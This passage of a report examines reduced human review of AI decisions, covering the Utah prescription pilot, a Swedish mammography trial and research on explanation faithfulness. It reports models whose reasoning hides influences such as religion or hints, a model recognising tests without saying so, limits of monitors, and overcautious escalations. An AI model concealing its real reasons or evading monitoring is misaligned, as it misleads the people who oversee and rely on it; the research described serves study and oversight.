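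The gate would hold back the first system and pass the second, which makes five times as many errors. A team could pass quickly just by giving its reviewers less time.

The AI and the reviewer also count as agreeing when they make the same error. For example, both might approve a dangerous drug because neither has seen a recent blood test.

One remedy is to have independent experts determine the right answer for a random sample of cases, including those where the AI and the reviewer agreed, without knowing which answer came from the AI and which from the reviewer. If the right answer will eventually become known, as when a patient later develops cancer, the hospital can wait for it. Both methods are slower than counting agreements, which is probably why agreement remains the usual measure. Agreement is still useful as an early warning, because a low rate is a reason to investigate.

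### What a sample catches after the gate

Once outputs take effect without approval, reviewers have to find whatever the gate missed by checking a random sample. If k harmful errors occur and reviewers check a share f of cases, the chance that the sample contains at least one of the errors is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Harmful errors that month | 5% sample | 10% sample | 25% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
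| 5 | 23% | 41% | 76% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | over 99% |

If five of a month's cases contain harmful errors and the organisation reviews a 10% sample, it has a 41% chance of detecting at least one of them, so more often than not it will detect none. For a 95% chance, it would have to review 45% of the cases. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 60%, the 41% chance drops to 27%.

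The longer sampling continues, the more likely it is to include a harmful error. If five such errors occur every month, a 10% sample has a 96% chance of including at least one within six months. By then, however, 30 people will have been harmed, and the sample will have included about three of their cases.

Reviewers can find more errors with the same amount of work if they know which cases are riskiest. Suppose all five errors fall in the riskiest fifth of the cases. If reviewers choose their whole 10% from that group, they will read half of it and have a 97% chance of finding at least one error. If they choose most of the 10% from that group and a small random sample from the other cases, they will do nearly as well, and they can still find out if they were wrong about which cases are risky.

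### When a gate has to reopen

The evidence used to approve a system for its next stage comes from one version of the software, used on one population. If either changes, the evidence becomes less relevant, even if nobody meant to change anything important.

Vendors update models to fix faults, reduce costs or approve more cases, and an update that improves average accuracy can introduce errors the old version never made. A hospital can test for this with fairly little effort by running the new version silently on cases the old one has already handled. If the two disagree on 150 of 10,000 cases, reviewers can concentrate on those 150. This comparison does not find mistakes that both versions make, so the hospital still needs evidence from the original gate about those mistakes.

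Changes in the cases are harder to notice because the software stays the same. For example, an AI might be wrong in 0.5% of simple cases and 4% of complex ones. If simple cases made up 90% of the trial, its overall error rate would be 0.85%. If more people then hear about the system and complex cases grow to 40%, the rate rises to 1.9%. This gradual mismatch between a system and its work is one form of what engineers call drift.

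A rule for returning to full review has to balance false alarms against delay. Suppose a service handles 1,000 cases a month, reviews a 10% sample, and normally has a 1% error rate, so the sample contains one error a month on average. If the service returned to full review whenever the sample contained four or more errors, it would have a false alarm about once every 54 months. If the error rate tripled, the sample would reach four errors in only 35% of months, so the service would take nearly three months on average to respond, and about 85 errors would occur in the meantime. Lowering the trigger to three would shorten the delay but cause a false alarm about once a year.

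Some signals can be tracked across every case, such as the share that the AI approves or the number of complaints. A sudden jump in approvals shows up within days, though it does not prove that anything is wrong. Organisations need such signals because reviewers may miss a decline in the AI's performance, as most participants in the heart-sound experiment did. Organisations also need to keep enough trained reviewers to carry out the rule for resuming full review.

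### Utah's prescription pilot

The best-documented attempt to write such gates into a contract is in Utah. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for Utah residents for $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The system checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health, then either recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

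Part 3C of the contract's safety protocol, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | AI approval rate, agreement with physicians, successful transmission to the pharmacy |
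| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, but the signed agreement requires review of all 1,000 patients' renewals.

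Part 3C lists these measures but sets no passing thresholds for them. It also specifies no result that would return the system to an earlier phase, although the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Several of the measures, such as transmission to the pharmacy and patient satisfaction, have little to do with safety.

#### In total or for each type of drug

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now passes the first gate separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. Before the state amended the rule, the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) instead gives the threshold as the first 250 patients, and Dinsmore, a law firm, gives it as the first 250 renewals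 of each drug class.

The amendment makes the gate much stronger by requiring 250 cases for each drug group. The original rule spread 250 prescriptions across about 190 drugs, so physicians might have checked only a handful for blood thinners before the AI could renew them by itself. With 250 cases, each group could in principle support its own bound of 1.2%. The agreement's list sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advances.

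The amended rule still has a weakness because it counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Many of those prescriptions may come from the same people, since Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". If one patient renews three drugs, a gap in that patient's history can affect all three, so 250 prescriptions may provide less information than 250 patients would.

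#### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. They look like this for every 1,000 requests:

| | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (72%) | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65 wanted more information |
| AI escalated to a physician (28%) | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87 found it overly cautious |

The errors tend to be the safer kind, since passing a straightforward case to a physician takes time but rarely harms anyone. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

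The 65 requests for more information matter more. A request for a recent laboratory result does not show that the renewal was wrong, so 9% is not an error rate. But in phase two, those prescriptions would reach the pharmacy before anyone asked for the additional information.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations, and the company had a second physician look at the cases where the first wanted more information. At least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommendations. In about 22 of every 1,000 requests, neither did. The 97% deserves less weight than the 91% because second physicians looked only at disagreements, so their opinions could only raise the agreement rate. This is a variant of the verification bias in the benefits example. For a fair check, the company would have needed to send them some of the 655 approvals too.

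*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible comparison, because nobody can expect an AI to agree with physicians 99% of the time if physicians agree with each other 91% of the time. But an agreement rate counts two physicians disagreeing over whether to order a routine test the same as an AI overlooking a dangerous interaction. The state did have the disagreements rated for risk. An early status update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy put the cases reported by then between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", with no serious safety incidents. Since a physician had to approve every renewal, the lack of incidents is evidence about the AI and the physicians together.

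The most important gap is that physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, and the AI normally had no access to the patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what might be missing, including recent kidney tests, a new diagnosis the patient did not mention, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. In any of these cases, the AI and the physician could agree and both be wrong.

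The state decided not to require access to records. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, by one estimate it cites, and a strict rule would shut many of them out. It recommended instead that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note why any refuse. It also proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs. For apixaban and two other drugs that prevent clots, the system would ask about bleeding before each refill, and patients would see a physician at about day 90. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a headache drug, have since come off the list.

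#### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

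The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said that practising clinicians had examined the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They promised to discuss the data with the board and said they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

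The reply is reasonable for phase one, though it assumes that the reviewing physicians catch the errors, and it does not answer the board's concern about what happens afterward. Two months later, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote that agreement rates do not "standing alone" establish that the tool is safe for independent use. It asked for independent evidence on whether the system misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors or affects some groups of patients worse than others, and urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until such evidence exists.

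The state counters in its memorandum that ordinary renewals are often not as careful as the board described. Covering clinicians work through queues of refill requests with limited review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill based on the dispensing record. The state also cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, so delay carries risks too. These points support comparing the AI with actual rather than ideal practice, but the pilot does not allow that comparison because it has no group of patients who renew in the ordinary way.

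#### Where the pilot stands

Doctronic's system, the best-known experiment in autonomous prescribing, was still in phase one at the latest report, and the state had begun an independent review of the company's data. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026 without any results from autonomous prescribing. Guidance from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy treats any continuation as a new decision for the office, and does not record that the office has made one.

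The state deserves credit for moving slowly. Its guidance says that missing a benchmark stops a company's advance rather than extending the timeline. The company's plans may be the next test of that caution. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where physicians had considered it overcautious, and Pavelle hopes to add drugs to the list. Either change would alter the system or its cases, so the 91% figure would no longer describe the system in use. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of this "scope creep" because vendors may face less scrutiny over later changes than over the original launch.

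Utah's later agreements set firmer thresholds. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, must reach more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's early results would have fallen short, even with the second physicians' opinions included. But Legion's reviewers may be less demanding than Doctronic's were, since such high thresholds give them a reason to be lenient.

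In October 2026 Utah added three pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. Outside evaluators joined the programme at the same time (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Nolla Health's pilot writes first prescriptions for acne creams. A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, checks those for the next 500 daily after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). Even if the first 100 cases had no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be 3%, which is easier to accept for acne cream than for heart drugs.

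For pilots of this kind, the state requires at least 95% agreement and no violations of the AI's absolute limits, such as pregnancy. After a critical failure, a data breach or a severe injury to a patient, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review. This is the clearest rollback rule in the programme, but it depends on somebody noticing the injury, and a slow rise in lesser errors would not trigger it.

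### A randomised test of less review in Sweden

The Swedish mammography trial of about 106,000 women directly tested reducing human review. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and only one read the rest, with the AI's score in view. In interim results, this cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

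Screening with AI found more cancers, but that alone could not show that less double reading was safe, because the extra cancers might have been slow-growing while single readers missed ones that were more dangerous. The researchers therefore waited to see how many women in each group received a cancer diagnosis between screenings. These interval cancers include the ones that screening missed, and they come to light whether or not anyone flagged the original mammogram, whereas checking a random sample of cleared mammograms would have depended on readers spotting what others had overlooked.

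Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, a 12% lower rate with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial did not show that the AI arrangement prevents interval cancers. It was designed to test whether the arrangement raised the rate by more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, which narrowly excludes an increase that large.

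This evidence supports dropping the second radiologist, but not the first, for mammograms with lower scores in a screening programme like Sweden's, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. The trial tested the software in use when women joined, in 2021 and 2022. A hospital that installs a newer version can reasonably rely on the trial for the general arrangement, but it still needs a silent comparison to check that the new version scores local mammograms at least as well.

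In Utah, the company's own physicians have so far agreed with the AI at a high rate under full review. This is a good reason to continue and to commission an independent check, but not yet to reduce review. If the check covers enough cases in a drug group and finds no serious errors, it could justify moving that group to phase two, in which a physician still sees every renewal soon afterwards and can phone the patient. Phase three removes most of that protection, and agreement between the physicians and the AI cannot show what effect that would have.

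A trial could test whether AI renewals are as safe without a physician's prior approval. The state could randomly assign patients to renewals with or without that approval, then follow both groups for drug reactions, hospital visits and lapses in treatment. Suppose that 1% of renewals with prior approval lead to some harm, and the state wants to rule out a rise to 1.5%. If the two arrangements are equally safe, the trial would need about 4,900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out that rise. The total, about 9,800, is nearly eight times the 1,250 patients that the original agreement required before review moved to a monthly sample.

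## Why explanations are demanded once review is reduced

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan, an AI system recommends refusing it, and a loan officer has to approve the refusal. If the officer reads her file and forms a view of her case, the officer can explain that view to her. How the AI reached its recommendation matters less, because the decision rests on the officer's judgement. Now suppose the bank switches to sampled review, where officers check 10% of refusals after the letters have gone out. Nobody at the bank has formed a view of the other 90%, so if her case is among them and she asks why the bank refused her, the answer has to come from the system.

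The argument for explanations starts from the loss of an officer's judgement. Without it, the bank can defend a refusal only with the system's record and reasons that apply to this applicant, and someone has to be able to test those reasons. The applicant would check them for mistakes about her, an auditor for reliance on things the system should ignore, such as religion, and the bank for faults that could spread to other decisions.

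Full review often does not supply the independent judgement that the argument assumes. In experiments, reviewers let many of the AI's errors through. If Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, as ProPublica reported, patients received decisions from doctors who had not judged their cases. Where review is this cursory, people need explanations well before anyone formally reduces it.

### What records, logs and appeals can do instead

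An accuracy record meets some of these needs without explaining anything. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 applications a year, and an independent check finds that 3% of the refusals were mistakes under the bank's own rules. A regulator can decide whether 3% is tolerable and check whether the rate is higher for some groups. But the 300 people the bank wrongly refused get the same letter as the other 9,700, and the 3% figure doesn't help them show that their own refusals were mistakes.

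An appeal gives the applicant a fresh human judgement, but only if she asks for one. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal its automated denials. At that rate, the bank would hear from 15 of the 300 wrongly refused applicants, assuming they were no more likely to appeal than other refused applicants. Appeals also work better when people know what they are disputing. If Michigan's unemployment agency had told claimants how its software averaged their earnings, many would have known to send weekly pay slips.

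Logs of inputs, outputs and software versions let the bank reconstruct a decision later. If the bank shares the inputs, the applicant can also spot a false one without knowing how the system works. Spotting errors becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Most of those mistakes will make no difference to the result. The simplest way to check whether one does is to correct the entry and run the system again, which doesn't require an explanation either.

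The applicant therefore needs an explanation more than auditors or the bank do, since they can manage largely with error rates, experiments and logs. She has to know which fact is worth disputing and whether the bank's reason was one it was allowed to use. She may also know something that isn't in her file, for example that she is about to sell her car and pay off half her debt, but she won't think to mention it unless she knows that her debt counted against her.

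### Five ways to explain one refusal

Say the bank's system gives each applicant a score and approves those with 60 or more. A typical applicant, with $7,500 of debt and no missed payments, scores 64. This applicant has $12,000 of debt, and her credit file shows two missed payments that actually belong to someone with a similar name. She scores 52. The bank could explain that in several ways:

| Kind of explanation | What the bank would send her | What she could check |
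|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Debt −9, missed payments −8, short time in job −2, savings +4, income +3 | Which entries mattered most |
| Counterfactual (the smallest change that would alter the result) | With $4,000 less debt, the bank would have approved the loan | Whether that change really does alter the result |
| Cited evidence | The credit-file entries for the two missed payments | Whether the entries are true and concern her |
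| Written rationale | Her debts are high and she has recently missed payments | Whether the reasons fit her file and the bank's policy |
| A model simple enough to read | The full list of points and the 60-point threshold | The whole calculation, and whether any factor should not be there |

Feature weights are easy to calculate here because the score is a simple sum. For a more complex model, they must be estimated. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several families of methods. One removes or masks an input and measures how much the output changes. Another fits a simple model that approximates the complex one on cases similar to the one being explained. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average an input's effect on the output over all combinations of the other inputs.

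These methods can disagree. Suppose the system also took 10 points from anyone who had both high debt and a short time in their job. Removing either fact would restore all 10 points, so a method that removes one input at a time would attribute 10 points to each, while Shapley values would attribute 5 to each. Both calculations are correct, but someone comparing letters from two banks could mistake a difference in method for a difference in lending policy.

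A counterfactual gives the applicant something to do, and the bank can verify it by running the system on the changed application. A decision usually has more than one counterfactual. This applicant would also have reached 60 with no missed payments, so a letter that mentioned only her debt would lead her to repay $4,000 when she needed to correct her credit file. Rudin objects that the smallest change can differ from person to person, and that a counterfactual gives no guidance on how to weigh circumstances outside the data.

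The cited evidence would expose the bank's mistake fastest, because the applicant would see that the account is not hers. But a citation shows only that the entry is in the file, and the system might have given it no weight. A written rationale is the easiest of the five to read but deserves the least trust without further testing, because a language model can write a sensible explanation for almost any decision, including the opposite one.

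### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Sun distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness (whether it reflects what produced the output) from its plausibility (whether it seems coherent to people) and its utility (whether it helps them with their task). Helping people catch errors is a form of utility, so testing for it requires experiments with users.

A simple model built to imitate a complex one may not explain it faithfully, even if the two usually agree. Rudin points out that an explanation model with 90% agreement is wrong one time in ten, and the reader cannot tell which time. Even when the predictions match, the explanation can be wrong. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation model that used race might match most of its predictions, and a defendant might then hear that he scored badly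 because he is black, although the original model never used his race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it used a simple model to analyse COMPAS.

A better test is to change only one thing in the case and see whether the decision and the stated reason change together. If the bank's letter gives missed payments as the reason for a low score, deleting them should raise the score. If changing the applicant's religion changes the decision but both letters mention only debt, the letters omit a factor that affected the decision.

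A single changed decision proves little, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Researchers therefore compare decisions on many applications, each with and without a change. Suppose they add a sentence to 1,000 applications and the decision changes in 60 of them. If the sentence made no difference, about 30 should change in each direction. A split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 attempts.

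*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automated this test for decisions about loans, job candidates and university applicants. One language model proposed factors that might matter and wrote paired versions of each application, with and without the factor. Seven other models then made the decisions and gave their reasoning. The researchers looked for factors that had a statistically significant effect on decisions but that the models cited as a justification in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

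They found such factors in every task. Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, rejected one and approved the other without giving religion as a reason for either decision. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Across 2,500 synthetic applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In the pairs where the decision changed, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

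Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 also favoured loan applications written in a formal style, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, again mostly without citing formality as a reason. An applicant refused because of her informal writing would see an ordinary comment about her finances and have no reason to suspect that her writing had affected the decision.

The method can test only factors that a person or model has proposed. Changing a name from male to female can change other impressions too, and the researchers' quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors because the paired versions also differed in unintended ways. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, the test detected 34 of 40 such biases. A factor that influences decisions is also not necessarily improper, so someone still has to decide, for example, whether a bank may prefer formal prose.

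### What reasoning models leave out

Many current language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning could explain the answer if it faithfully reflects how the model reached it. Several studies have tested this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the largest of these tests, on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently better. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

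| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models' explanations were least likely to mention the influences most common in an office, such as an earlier decision or a senior person's opinion, which many loan files contain. They more often mentioned a stolen answer key, which few loan files contain.

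These percentages depend heavily on how responses are judged. Young's main method used another language model to judge whether the reasoning actually depended on the hint. A second method, which gave an overall rate of 82.6%, accepted any response that contained a suitable phrase, such as a mention of the professor, and sent only the rest to a panel of models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Earlier work by Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, compared with 74.8% in Young's study, which used more explicit hints and possibly a newer version of the model. An organisation given a single faithfulness percentage by a vendor should ask how the vendor measured it.

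Another of Young's results matters more for the refused applicant, who would normally see the model's final answer but not its reasoning. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and about 28.6% of the final answers contained an acknowledgment of the hint. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A bank that based its letters on the final answers would leave out information it already had.

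A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, even if it mentions every influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites experiments on models' internal activity which found that, in some models, the answer is fixed early but the written reasoning continues as if it were still open.

There is some evidence that training models to reason helps. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models were significantly better than other models at describing the cues that had influenced them. Arcuschin and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a similar model without this training. Both models cited about 97% of the proposed factors and had the same number of unstated biases. The results may differ because a planted hint stands out in a test question, whereas an applicant's religion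 or writing style is one ordinary detail among many.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. If an applicant's religion is listed there as a factor against her, an auditor has a strong reason to investigate. But even if religion is absent from a thousand files, the auditor cannot conclude that it played no part in the decisions.

### Translating a model's internal activity

Reading a model's reasoning may also catch less in future. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers worry about this because more of a model's thinking may happen without appearing in its text. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI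 develops.

The alternative is to examine the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe these numbers in words and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain a lot of information about the original activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to find cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this, and they confirmed their findings with other methods.

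The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. A description could help the second copy of the model rebuild the numbers and still mislead a human reader. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A bank might reasonably use such a tool to choose which refusals an officer should look at, but it should not copy the translation into a refusal letter as the reason. Many banks could not produce a translation anyway, because a company that uses a model through a provider's interface usually has no access to the model's internal activity.

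### Readable models or validated performance

Rudin's answer is to stop explaining complex models and use models that people can read. The explanation is then the model itself, so it is faithful by construction. One way to build such a model is to have a computer search for the set of rules that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the model gains a rule only if that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, this kind of search produced a model with three rules. It predicts that someone will be arrested again within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences at any age. According to Rudin, it is about as accurate as COMPAS.

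Those rules are open to criticism. The first counts against every man aged 18 to 20 in the data, whatever he has done. But a defendant's lawyer can easily see that and object to it, which is much harder with a secret formula that has 130 inputs.

Rudin argues that people usually don't have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least when the data are a table of meaningful facts. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpretable results helped the team find faults in the data, which improved the predictions far more than the choice of algorithm did. She proposes banning complex models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. A milder version would require organisations that introduce a complex model to report how well readable ones perform on the same task.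 This would take little work and show how often the complexity is worthwhile.

Rudin's case is strongest for something like the bank's loan score and weaker for X-rays and conversations, where the raw data are pixels or speech and complex models perform far better. She believes that designers can make even image models partly interpretable without losing accuracy, but nobody can read one the way they would read a list of rules. Readable models also take time and expertise to build, and companies find them harder to sell.

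In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that whether a medical system works should matter more than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. Convincing theories have also led doctors to use treatments that trials later showed to be useless or harmful. On this view, insisting on an explanation, which may itself be wrong, could deny patients a more accurate tool.

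Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map shows which part of an X-ray influenced the software, but not why, and a doctor is likely to fill the gap with whatever reason seems sensible. They recommended thorough validation instead of explanations of individual cases. Rudin makes the same complaint about heat maps, using the example of a photograph of a dog for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

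The usual reply is that a system can be accurate on average and still be wrong, or act unlawfully, in one person's case. Validation cannot fully rule this out. In the loan example, counting somebody else's two missed payments against the applicant would barely change the bank's overall accuracy. Religious discrimination might not lower it either, since a model can unlawfully use an applicant's religion and predict repayment just as well. Some laws also entitle people to reasons, however accurate the decision-maker is.

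Validation is harder for lending than for medicine. A hospital can follow patients whose X-rays the AI cleared and count the cancers that appear later, but a bank can learn whether the people it refused would have repaid only by lending to some of them as a test. London's standard is therefore hardest to meet for the decisions people most want to contest. These decisions are often based on tabular data, for which Rudin's readable models are most practical.

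The man with the cough wants to know whether he has cancer, and he has no missed payment to dispute. He needs an explanation less than he needs software with a low, independently measured rate of missed cancers and a radiologist who will read his X-ray if he is still worried.

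## Whether explanations help people catch errors

Explanations also go to the people who still review the AI's outputs. A loan officer who learns that the AI refused a loan because of two missed payments may notice that the payments were someone else's. An explanation helps reviewers catch errors if it leads them to reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. Studies should test this against reviewers who see the same AI answer without an explanation, because a comparison with no AI at all would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the answer.

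Average accuracy can't show whether an explanation helps people catch errors. Suppose loan officers review 1,000 recommendations, 800 right and 200 wrong, and an officer who rejects a recommendation makes the opposite decision.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 640 of 800 | 740 of 800 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 100 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
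| Correct decisions | 740 (74%) | 800 (80%) |
| Overreliance | 50% | 70% |

The officers make more correct decisions with the explanation, but they also accept 40 more wrong recommendations. Accuracy rises only because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one. If the AI were wrong half the time, the same changes in behaviour would lower accuracy from 65% to about 61%. The bank could also have reached 80% by accepting every recommendation without review.

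### More agreement with right and wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked for this pattern by asking 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the workers, with 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions correct. Some workers saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

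People working with the AI did better than either alone in all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, workers were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explaining the AI's top answer tended to raise accuracy when that answer was right. When it was wrong, the explanation lowered accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions, though not on book reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant average effect of explanations when they pooled experiments, but gains and losses like these can easily cancel out in an average.

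Human explanations did not solve the problem. People wrote the arguments for the logic questions, and they made a plausible case for wrong answers as well as right ones. On the reviews, replacing the AI's highlights with a person's made no significant difference. Bansal and colleagues also tried arguing for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. Workers then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

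The largest recent experiment suggests that explanations from a language model make people worse at catching errors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Everyone judged 12 images with and without AI help, and the AI was right about ten of them. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed with the AI's help.

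| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Also a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Also similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Also a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations raised average accuracy the most, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the answer and confidence alone. They also lowered accuracy the most when the AI was wrong, so they fail the test in the same way as the invented loan explanations. At these rates, they would raise average accuracy with any AI that is wrong less than about 42% of the time, and a company that measured only the average would probably choose them.

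GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote explanations to justify whatever answer a separate image classifier gave. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Anyone could confirm this from the photograph, but harmless moles can be lopsided too, so it did not show that the mole was melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely invented signs of disease. They more often cited signs that were ambiguous or only partly present, which are harder for a lay person to dispute.

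The same research included 153 primary care physicians, who named possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions. They benefited from the AI's help whether or not it was right, and they benefited most when they saw only its answer and confidence. This is some evidence that medical training protects people from persuasive explanations, but the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Their task was also different from the public's and much harder, so the two groups cannot be compared directly.

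### Heat maps for clinicians

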